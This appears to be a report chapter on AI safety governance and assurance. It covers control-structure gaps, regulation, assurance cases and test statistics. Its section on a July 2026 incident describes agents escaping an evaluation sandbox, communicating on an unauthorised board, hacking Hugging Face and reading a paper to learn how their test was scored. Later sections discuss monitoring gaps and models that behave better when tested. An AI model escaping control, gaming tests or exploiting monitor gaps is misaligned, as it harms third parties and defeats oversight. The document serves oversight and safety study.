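Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the documents name someone who can expand deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This is slightly too strong, because their own table lists restricting deployment among the same executive's scaling decisions. However, the documents don't name anyone who can withdraw a model already in use, although the company is said to have some ability to do this.

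All of these are gaps in the public record. A company may have an owner for every action but not have published it, so the study doesn't prove a fault at any company. A company could show that it has the four missing owners by publishing their job titles.

### A shutdown that comes too late

In the STPA, the researchers identified eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match the model's actual abilities. A related unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the team recognises the danger but takes too long to get a decision, or because the warning sits in a queue before anyone sees it.

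The public record suggests that this delay could be long. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have described monitors that review a session after it ends. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged case. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first ten minutes, a person might not see it until 8 hours and 20 minutes after the harmful action. A quicker decision procedure would save little of that time, so to shorten the delay substantially, the company would have to monitor the agent while it works.

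### How ordinary work can weaken safeguards

The researchers used FRAM, which traces how everyday variation combines, to identify four ways a well-designed set of safeguards could weaken without any part failing. The last column of the table lists a suggested countermeasure for each.

| Pattern | How it develops | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in several controls at once | Busy staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the workload grows | Review all exceptions together every month |
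| A sudden change of model | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old one | Retest the monitors before giving the new model access |
| A codebase full of the agent's work | The agent writes more of the code and tests that people use to judge its later work | Keep some tests that the agent can't change |
| Review shaped by the agent's explanation | The reviewer reads the agent's reasons along with the code, and looks for confirmation | Have some reviewers read the code first |

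The first pattern matters because increases in the safeguards' miss rates multiply. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous changes, independently of one another. All four will miss 1 dangerous change in 10,000. If pressure to work faster doubles each miss rate to 20 percent, all four will miss 16 in 10,000 (0.2⁴). A manager who looked at one safeguard at a time would see only a doubling and underestimate the 16-fold increase in dangerous changes that get through.

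FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They can't say whether any of these patterns is occurring or how severe it is. The method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that works against its safeguards. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns and loss scenarios, which may have influenced what the researchers considered. They deliberately don't rank their findings, and they recommend that companies repeat the analysis with their own records.

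### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to find answers to the test.

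The test relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet, but that isolation depended partly on a software service they shared. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also ran these evaluations without many of the safeguards that protect its products. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not use them here. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate knowing what had happened.

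Staff had several chances to act:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Staff found unusual activity after a service outage | They repaired the service and resumed the evaluations |
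| 19 July | A security alert showed more unusual activity | They began stopping the evaluations, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after that alert. OpenAI therefore had feedback. Other staff had already seen the agents communicating, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not understand how much they were doing it.

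The later corrections suggest that responsibilities had been unclear. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would pause it if they were unsure whether the alert was false.

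OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor raises a concern. Together, the two limits allow up to an hour before a pause. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It wrote these rules after the incident, so only drills or real alerts can show how well they work.

The report describes two bodies above the response teams. The Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. In a control diagram, a recommendation is feedback to the leaders, so an analyst still has to ask which leader must decide and by when. Policies also need an owner. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety framework,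 most of which dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

OpenAI is only partly convincing when it attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. Difficult tasks and long runs were normal in the test, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One team had also seen the message board in May. A later review found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings during training, which had sometimes rewarded them for it.

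The incident fits two of the generic study's findings, since warnings reached decision-makers late and the power to stop or restart a run needed clarifying. It also exposes weaknesses in the study. Carlucci and colleagues discarded a pattern involving exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, as unrealistic with the controls they had assumed, but that judgement depends on how well the controls work. They also drew the system boundary around the AI company, which leaves out a victim such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. A wider diagram would include a quick way to warn outsiders and ask them what they have seen.

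### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but none of the three earlier occasions when staff might have stopped the agents, so the investigation was better suited to examining how the agents behaved than how the company responded.

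METR has also asked AI companies to systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the central questions would be what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. An investigator using CAST would also ask why each decision to continue seemed reasonable to the staff involved.

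Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior posts, rewarding habitual critics, and holding critical reviews after near misses. The alert on 27 June was a good opportunity for such a review, because agents had already broken the rules but had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

### Dobbe's criticism of the International AI Safety Report

The focus on models also affects the advice governments receive. The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response published days later, argued that the report confused safety with the reliability of models. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and filters, which left out users and organisations. It defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. The report mentioned the need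 for system safety, but not in its executive summary.

Dobbe worries that a narrow definition hides some remedies, such as staff training, working procedures or a ban on a particular use. He points out that aviation can use imperfect weather forecasts safely because pilots train for sudden changes and receive new measurements in flight. He also argues that some safety-critical work may need simpler models, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

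The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), answers part of this criticism. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who led the earlier study of STPA on three AI systems, was a core writer. The report examines how companies manage risk as well as how models behave. It concludes that companies' voluntary safety frameworks may not be enough on their own to ensure effective risk management, and that there are no standardised external audits. It also states that the effect of technical safeguards depends on the social and organisational setting.

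But much of the second edition's emphasis is still technical. Its example of layered protection combines a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and content monitors, all of which are software. Its scope is also narrower, covering only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition covered bias and privacy, which matter in cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but the second largely leaves these to other assessments. The second edition is closer than the first to Dobbe's view of how companies should manage risk, though it covers fewer of the harms he worries about.

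Model tests are still necessary under Dobbe's argument, because a hospital can't design safe working procedures around a model without knowing how often it makes mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend system analysis alongside model evaluation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also include system safety assessment in their research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so companies need stronger incentives to use them.

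### What the law requires developers to disclose

Three US states have laws that require large AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, produce quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

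New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

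The next table compares these duties with what an analyst would need to know.

| Question | Closest legal duty | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop or withdraw a model? | Published safety framework | The post that holds the power |
| Who keeps the safeguards' rules up to date? | Published safety framework | An owner for each set of rules |
| Are the safeguards weakening? | California's quarterly summaries | Figures on monitoring, reviewers' workload and exceptions |
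| Do the safeguards work in practice? | Illinois's annual audits | Access to internal records, if the audit covers only documents |
| What went wrong? | Incident reports | Earlier warnings that nobody classed as incidents |

Carlucci and colleagues want regular figures on what share of agent activity is monitored, how long it takes to intervene after an alert, and how much code agents write compared with reviewers' capacity. They also want sample checks of review quality, and figures on the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They report that current AI regulation doesn't generally require such data.

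Illinois's audits could fill much of this gap, depending on what the auditors examine. Auditors who only check whether a company follows its own framework won't notice if that framework gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. The inspectors at Shell's Moerdijk plant had a similar problem, because they mostly checked that the right procedures were on file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also acknowledge that it is too early to tell whether laws such as SB 53 reduce harm.

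### The security cost of disclosure

Detailed figures could help attackers. A list of exceptions shows where the safeguards are weakest, and response times for alerts show how long an intruder has before anyone reacts. AI agents could use the information too. During the July incident, some of OpenAI's agents read a published paper about their test to work out how it was scored.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish combined or partly redacted figures and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Job titles and powers could mostly be public, since an attacker gains little from learning that the duty security manager can stop any run. The location of a gap in monitoring should go only to the auditor.

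A published percentage can mislead if it leaves out important activities. OpenAI had reported monitoring about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, but the July incident happened in evaluations where those monitors weren't running. Companies should therefore publish what a percentage covers and give the auditor a list of every activity it excludes.

Confidential disclosure creates a security risk, because an auditor who holds several companies' records is an attractive target. The auditor could reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at each company and taking away only the conclusions.

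### Whether regulators are too slow to act as controllers

One objection to including regulators in the control structure is that they can't keep up with AI. The July incident supports this. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so even a regulator who received a report within 72 hours of discovery could not have stopped them.

The usual remedy for a slow control loop is to give the decision to a lower level that gets information sooner, and to check that this level does its job. A regulator can therefore leave control of the agent to the company and check that the company is able to stop it. For example, the regulator could require the company to show in unannounced monthly drills that a named person can stop any run within 30 minutes. If the company failed three of its first six drills, the regulator could restrict the company's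 tests before an accident happened.

Annual audits are less suited to rapid change. The agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. An audit on a random day would have had about a 1 in 8 chance of falling in that period (46 ÷ 365), and the auditor would still have had to notice the problem. A new model or a large increase in an agent's access should therefore trigger a review before the next annual audit.

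Penalties work even more slowly, but the prospect of one can influence what managers spend on safety beforehand. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about six weeks after the break-in, and that other states asked it to preserve documents. But fines have to be large enough to matter. Under the RAISE Act, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Delaying a new model could easily cost such a company more than the fine, so the regulator would also need the power to stop unsafe work.

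## How to judge whether the system is assured

Anyone who can shut down a system must also decide whether to let it operate in the first place. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will cause certain harms very rarely or not at all. An assurance case sets out those reasons so that others can check them. It contains claims about the system, evidence from tests and observations, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

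### A small case for the hospital's queue

Suppose the hospital has repaired its referral queue. The software now sends unreadable letters to a clerk, and alerts the duty manager when any letter has waited one working day. The medical director has to decide whether to approve it. The engineers' main claim is:

*Until 30 June 2027, with version 4 of the model and no more than 400 letters a day, fewer than 1 in 100 urgent letters will wait unread for more than two working days.*

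Each condition reduces what the evidence has to cover. To support the claim that "the queue is safe", the engineers would need evidence about every model version and workload.

The assurance case uses the results of the hazard analysis directly. Its main claim is that the hazard will not occur more often than a stated numerical limit. The constraints become supporting claims, the loss scenarios become doubts that the case must answer, and the assumptions become conditions under which the main claim holds.

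| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts found the important causes of delay | Two people drew the control diagram separately and compared versions | Neither diagram includes the clinics that send the letters |
| The alarm covers every letter | 500 letters chosen at random from the queue's archive all had the correct arrival date | Some letters may never have reached the archive |
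| After an alarm, a nurse reads the letter within one working day | 30 unannounced drills, all on time | No drill took place during a staff shortage |
| The hospital uses the version it tested | The contract obliges the supplier to announce new versions | The supplier may change other software without notice |

If the alarm covers every letter and a nurse reads each overdue letter within a day, no letter waits more than two days, whatever score the model gave it.

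### How a complete case can rest on a weak premise

Every claim in the table has evidence, but the 500 tests, which found no failures, used letters from the archive, and the archive contains only letters that reached the queue. If an old fax machine loses 1 letter in 200 before anyone scans it, the hospital loses two letters a day, and no sample from the archive could include them. The alarm can't detect them either, because the software has no record of when they arrived.

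A better test would start outside the system. Clinics could send 500 dummy letters among the real ones, and the hospital could count how many reach the queue. If 1 in 200 letters goes missing, the chance that all 500 arrive is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 percent. The hospital could also compare the clinics' sending records with the queue every day to catch losses after the test ends.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that the weak part is usually the argument connecting the evidence to the claims. A team can state clear claims, collect plenty of evidence and satisfy every procedure without anyone examining whether the test results apply to the system in use. The paper considers this kind of gap the main problem in assuring AI agents.

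Bloomfield and Rushby want people to challenge an assurance case until no remaining doubt could overturn it. In practice, for each claim, someone outside the project can write down one reason it might be false. The team then has to answer with evidence, change the design, or name the person who accepts the risk.

### What a test without failures can support

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, engineers look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

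(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If all 500 dummy letters arrive, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that it loses no more than 0.6 percent of letters. One lost letter raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.95 percent.

The 30 drills support a much weaker bound of 10 percent (3/30). That may still be enough if few letters depend on the alarm. If 2 percent of urgent letters wait long enough to trigger it, nurses would read at most 0.2 percent of urgent letters too late (10 percent of 2 percent). Adding the 0.6 percent that might never arrive gives 0.8 percent, which is within the claim. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence in both together is at least 90 percent. With 2,500 urgent letters a year, up to 20 could still be late, and the medical director has to decide whether that is acceptable.

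The number of trials needed rises quickly as the potential loss becomes more serious. The next table uses Bloomfield and Rushby's labels for levels of assurance and is based on an assumed rate of one trial a minute, day and night.

| Level of assurance | Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in a thousand | 3,000 | 2 days |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
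| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 5.7 million years |

Software developers can run a thousand copies of their system at once, so three million trials might take only two days. They would still need three million realistic cases and a way to judge each result. If a person spent two minutes on each result, judging them all would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

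Aircraft makers face the same limit. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing, roughly what a critical aircraft system would need, would take a single copy of the system about 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also inspect the design and the code for faults. If this makes them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, then any number of test hours without failure makes ten times as many further hours without failure likely. A new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year would need only 10,000 hours of testing, and that year's flights would then support a longer prediction.

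Most of this confidence comes from the inspection. Suppose the inspection leaves a 5 percent chance that the system has faults, and that a faulty system fails at whatever rate makes the prediction least reliable. After n hours without failure, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is at least 96 percent, but it would have been at least 95 percent with no testing. Nobody can inspect a large learned model closely enough to be 95 percent sure it has no faults, so its developers can't use this argument. Pilot programs that relax oversight in stages, like Utah's for AI prescriptions, have to rely much more on the cases they observe.

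The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers chose them at random from real use. If clinics send 20 dummy letters a day for 25 days, the hospital has tested the fax line 500 times, but on only 25 days. For a fault that affects a whole day's letters, such as a network failure, the bound is 3/25, or 12 percent of days.

### When the figure no longer applies

A change in conditions can make the bound wrong even if the software stays the same. Suppose 50 of the 500 dummy letters came by fax and the rest electronically. Fifty trials without a loss support a loss rate of no more than 6 percent for faxes. If a cyberattack then forces most clinics back to fax, so that 60 percent of letters arrive that way, the hospital could be losing 3.6 percent of all letters. That rate is six times the original bound but still consistent with the test results.

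The trials also provide no direct evidence about a new model version, because none of them used it. The hospital can keep the results for parts that don't depend on the model, such as the fax line. But the estimate that 2 percent of urgent letters trigger the alarm came from version 4. If version 5 scores more urgent letters too low and 10 percent trigger the alarm, up to 1 percent of urgent letters could be read late after an alarm. Another 0.6 percent might not arrive, so the total could reach 1.6 percent, and the engineers can no longer support their claim. The extra alarms might also make the nurses slower than they were in the drills.

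Agents can change without an announced update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory is no longer quite the system engineers tested the week before. An agent also works in steps, so an early mistake becomes the input to the next step. If each of 20 steps is right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the agent will complete only about 82 percent of tasks correctly.

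They conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower ones are possible if the methods mature. For the council's housing-benefit agent, the claims might be:

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits on the task | The agent handles only routine messages to existing claimants |
| Correctness of the whole sequence | The agent opened the right record and applied the current rules, as well as producing the right letter |
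| A rule that a program enforces | The messaging tool blocks every recipient who is not on the claimant's list |
| Known variation between runs | In 50 runs of the same case, the agent gave the same decision at least 49 times |

Running one case 50 times measures how much the results vary, but it doesn't count as testing 50 different cases. Each claim also needs an expiry condition and an owner. For example, the head of service might have to suspend the agent after six months, a model update or a change in benefit law, until staff have repeated the tests. Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise such agents, so the council would need separate evidence of how often its officers catch the agent's errors.

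### Other ways to gain assurance

An assurance case can draw on several other kinds of work, which some organisations treat as sufficient by themselves.

| Form of assurance | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level assurance case | Reasons to accept a stated risk in a stated use | Hazards nobody found and premises nobody questioned | Work by several specialists, repeated after changes |
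| Model evaluation | How one version of a model responds to chosen inputs | Other inputs, the rest of the system, and whether the model behaves differently outside tests | Cheap to repeat but expensive to make realistic |
| Alignment training | Better average behaviour, if evaluations confirm it | How many rare faults remain | Developers' time and computing, and sometimes refusals of useful work |
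| Formal verification | A program meets its specification in every case the proof covers | Whether the specification and the assumptions are right | Specialist time and a simpler design |
| Conformity with a product standard | Developers did the work the standard asks for | Whether that work was enough for this system | Documents, tests and often an outside assessor |
| Certified management system | The organisation has assigned roles and holds regular reviews | Whether a particular product is safe | Staff time and repeated audits |

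Developers use alignment training to change a model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding honest answers, and model evaluations to measure how well the training worked. A hospital needs these evaluations to estimate how many urgent letters the model will score too low, but they can't detect a broken fax line.

Formal verification gives the strongest result within its limits. Engineers could prove that the council's messaging tool never sends a message to anyone off the list, for every possible message, including those they haven't tested. Bloomfield and Rushby separate whether the program matches its specification, which a proof can show, from whether the specification matches what people need. The proof would hold even if a former partner were on the list by mistake. For a large learned model, the hard part is writing any specification at all, because nobody has a formal definition of an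 urgent letter.

Certification can also create false confidence. The airport in the Comair accident had passed its last three inspections with full marks. Similarly, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation, is useful evidence that someone will review the queue after an update, but it doesn't show that the review will find the problem.

### The status of the main standards

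**Road vehicles.** In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification on AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI components. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision. On 7 October, ISO registered two parts of a full International Standard, one on general requirements and one on definitions.

UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and requires developers to provide a safety case. The latest edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with the newer ISO 5083 because older car standards are insufficient for highly automated driving.

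SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. They had hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published, a supplier can only claim conformity with a draft.

The first edition will also have a narrow scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Developers can't apply it to functions that need more than level C assurance, the middle of aviation's five levels. It leaves out security and human factors. In the slides, safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds. This comes close to confusing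 reliability with safety, which Leveson warned about. The draft reduces this problem by requiring a hazard assessment first.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements across all industries for AI in functional safety, which concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI as a design tool. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. The specification follows ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks.

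The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. On 9 December 2026, it published a draft successor for comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026), in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. An organisation whose stakeholders regard misinformation as a loss should keep it in the hazard analysis, even if the final framework omits it.

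### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

People disagree about how much an assurance case should depend on the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe AI", a model that people can trust on its own, with "safe use of AI", a system that stays safe when its model is wrong. They want engineers to pursue the second and stop trying to align models.

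They argue first that nobody can say how safe a model needs to be without knowing its use. A model that answers questions about drug doses needs to be safer than one that answers questions about opening hours, because its mistakes can kill people rather than just inconvenience them. Once engineers know the model's purpose, they can identify the possible harms, work out how rare those must be, and design protections that keep them that rare.

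Their second argument, which they also make for runtime guards, is that training and careful prompts leave a huge number of faults that are each rare, so protection has to come from outside the model.

A model can also cause harm without malfunctioning, as when a criminal asks it for help with a cyberattack and gets it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to look at the deployed system and its users.

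Their slogan overstates their argument. In the same paper they call internal tuning "welcome and necessary", though insufficient, and in their longer report they accept that many systems need both approaches. There they treat the choice as how much "credit", from none to full, an assurance case gives to the model's own trustworthiness. They also played down the risks of much more capable AI because in 2025 they thought it was a long way off. Progress since then has made that judgement out of date, so their approach has to work for models more capable than the people and programs that check them.

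External checks may not work for such models. A guard blocks what its designers anticipated, and a more capable model may find a route they missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a tested environment through flaws nobody knew about. If the guard is itself an AI, somebody has to show that it is trustworthy, which raises the problem of safe AI again. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the models they monitor. This is feasible where checking the work is easier than doing it, as with a proof, but much harder for a long research project or a large body of code.

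The model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when nothing prevents it, also determine how often the guard is needed. Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a year and the guard misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. The guard will miss about 100 harmful actions a year if the agent attempts one in every 100 tasks, but about one a century if it attempts one in every million. The guard would also miss a larger share of harmful actions if the model searched for gaps in it. Good dispositions also stay with the model when a customer installs it without a guard.

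It is difficult to prove that a model has the dispositions its developers claim. To support a failure rate of 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million realistic tasks without a failure. Even that many would not be enough if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one. A claim about dispositions is therefore likely to be among the weakest in the assurance case, even when it is true.

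The choice depends on whether designers can list the permitted actions and force every action through the guard. The council's agent has only two tools, and a fixed list of permitted recipients will stop a capable model as reliably as a weak one, provided the agent can't edit the list or reach another channel. The assurance case for that agent therefore needs to assume very little about the model. An agent that writes and runs code with internet access can take too many actions to list, so its safety depends partly on dispositions that nobody can measure well. Its owners should limit its access, invest in alignment, and avoid using it where a single failure would be irreversible.

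### Questions for the reviewer

The reviewer should not report to the manager responsible for the launch date. Before reading the case, the reviewer should decide which answers would stop approval. Such an answer doesn't always end the project. The hospital could keep its queue by having nurses read every letter in order of arrival until the dummy-letter test is finished, or the council could let its agent write drafts but not send them.

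| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, and for which use, version, workload and period? | "The system is safe", with no limits or expiry date |
| Which loss scenarios have no safeguard? | A serious one has neither a safeguard nor a named person who accepted the risk |
| How rare must the failure be, and how rare does the evidence show it to be? | The loss requires 1 in a million, and the only evidence is 500 clean tests |
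| Where did the test cases come from? | From the system's own records, or from cases the developers picked |
| Who outside the project tried to defeat the argument? | Nobody, or the team dismissed the doubts without evidence |
| What happens if the model behaves as badly as it can? | An irreversible loss that nothing outside the model would prevent |
| How often does the guard miss the model's actual errors? | Nobody has measured this, and the case multiplies two separate error rates |
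| Can the human overseers do their job at the planned workload? | Careful checks take longer than the time available |
| What has changed since the tests? | The model version, the users or the data are different, and nobody has reviewed the case |
| Who can withdraw the system, and how quickly? | A committee that meets monthly, when harm could occur within hours |
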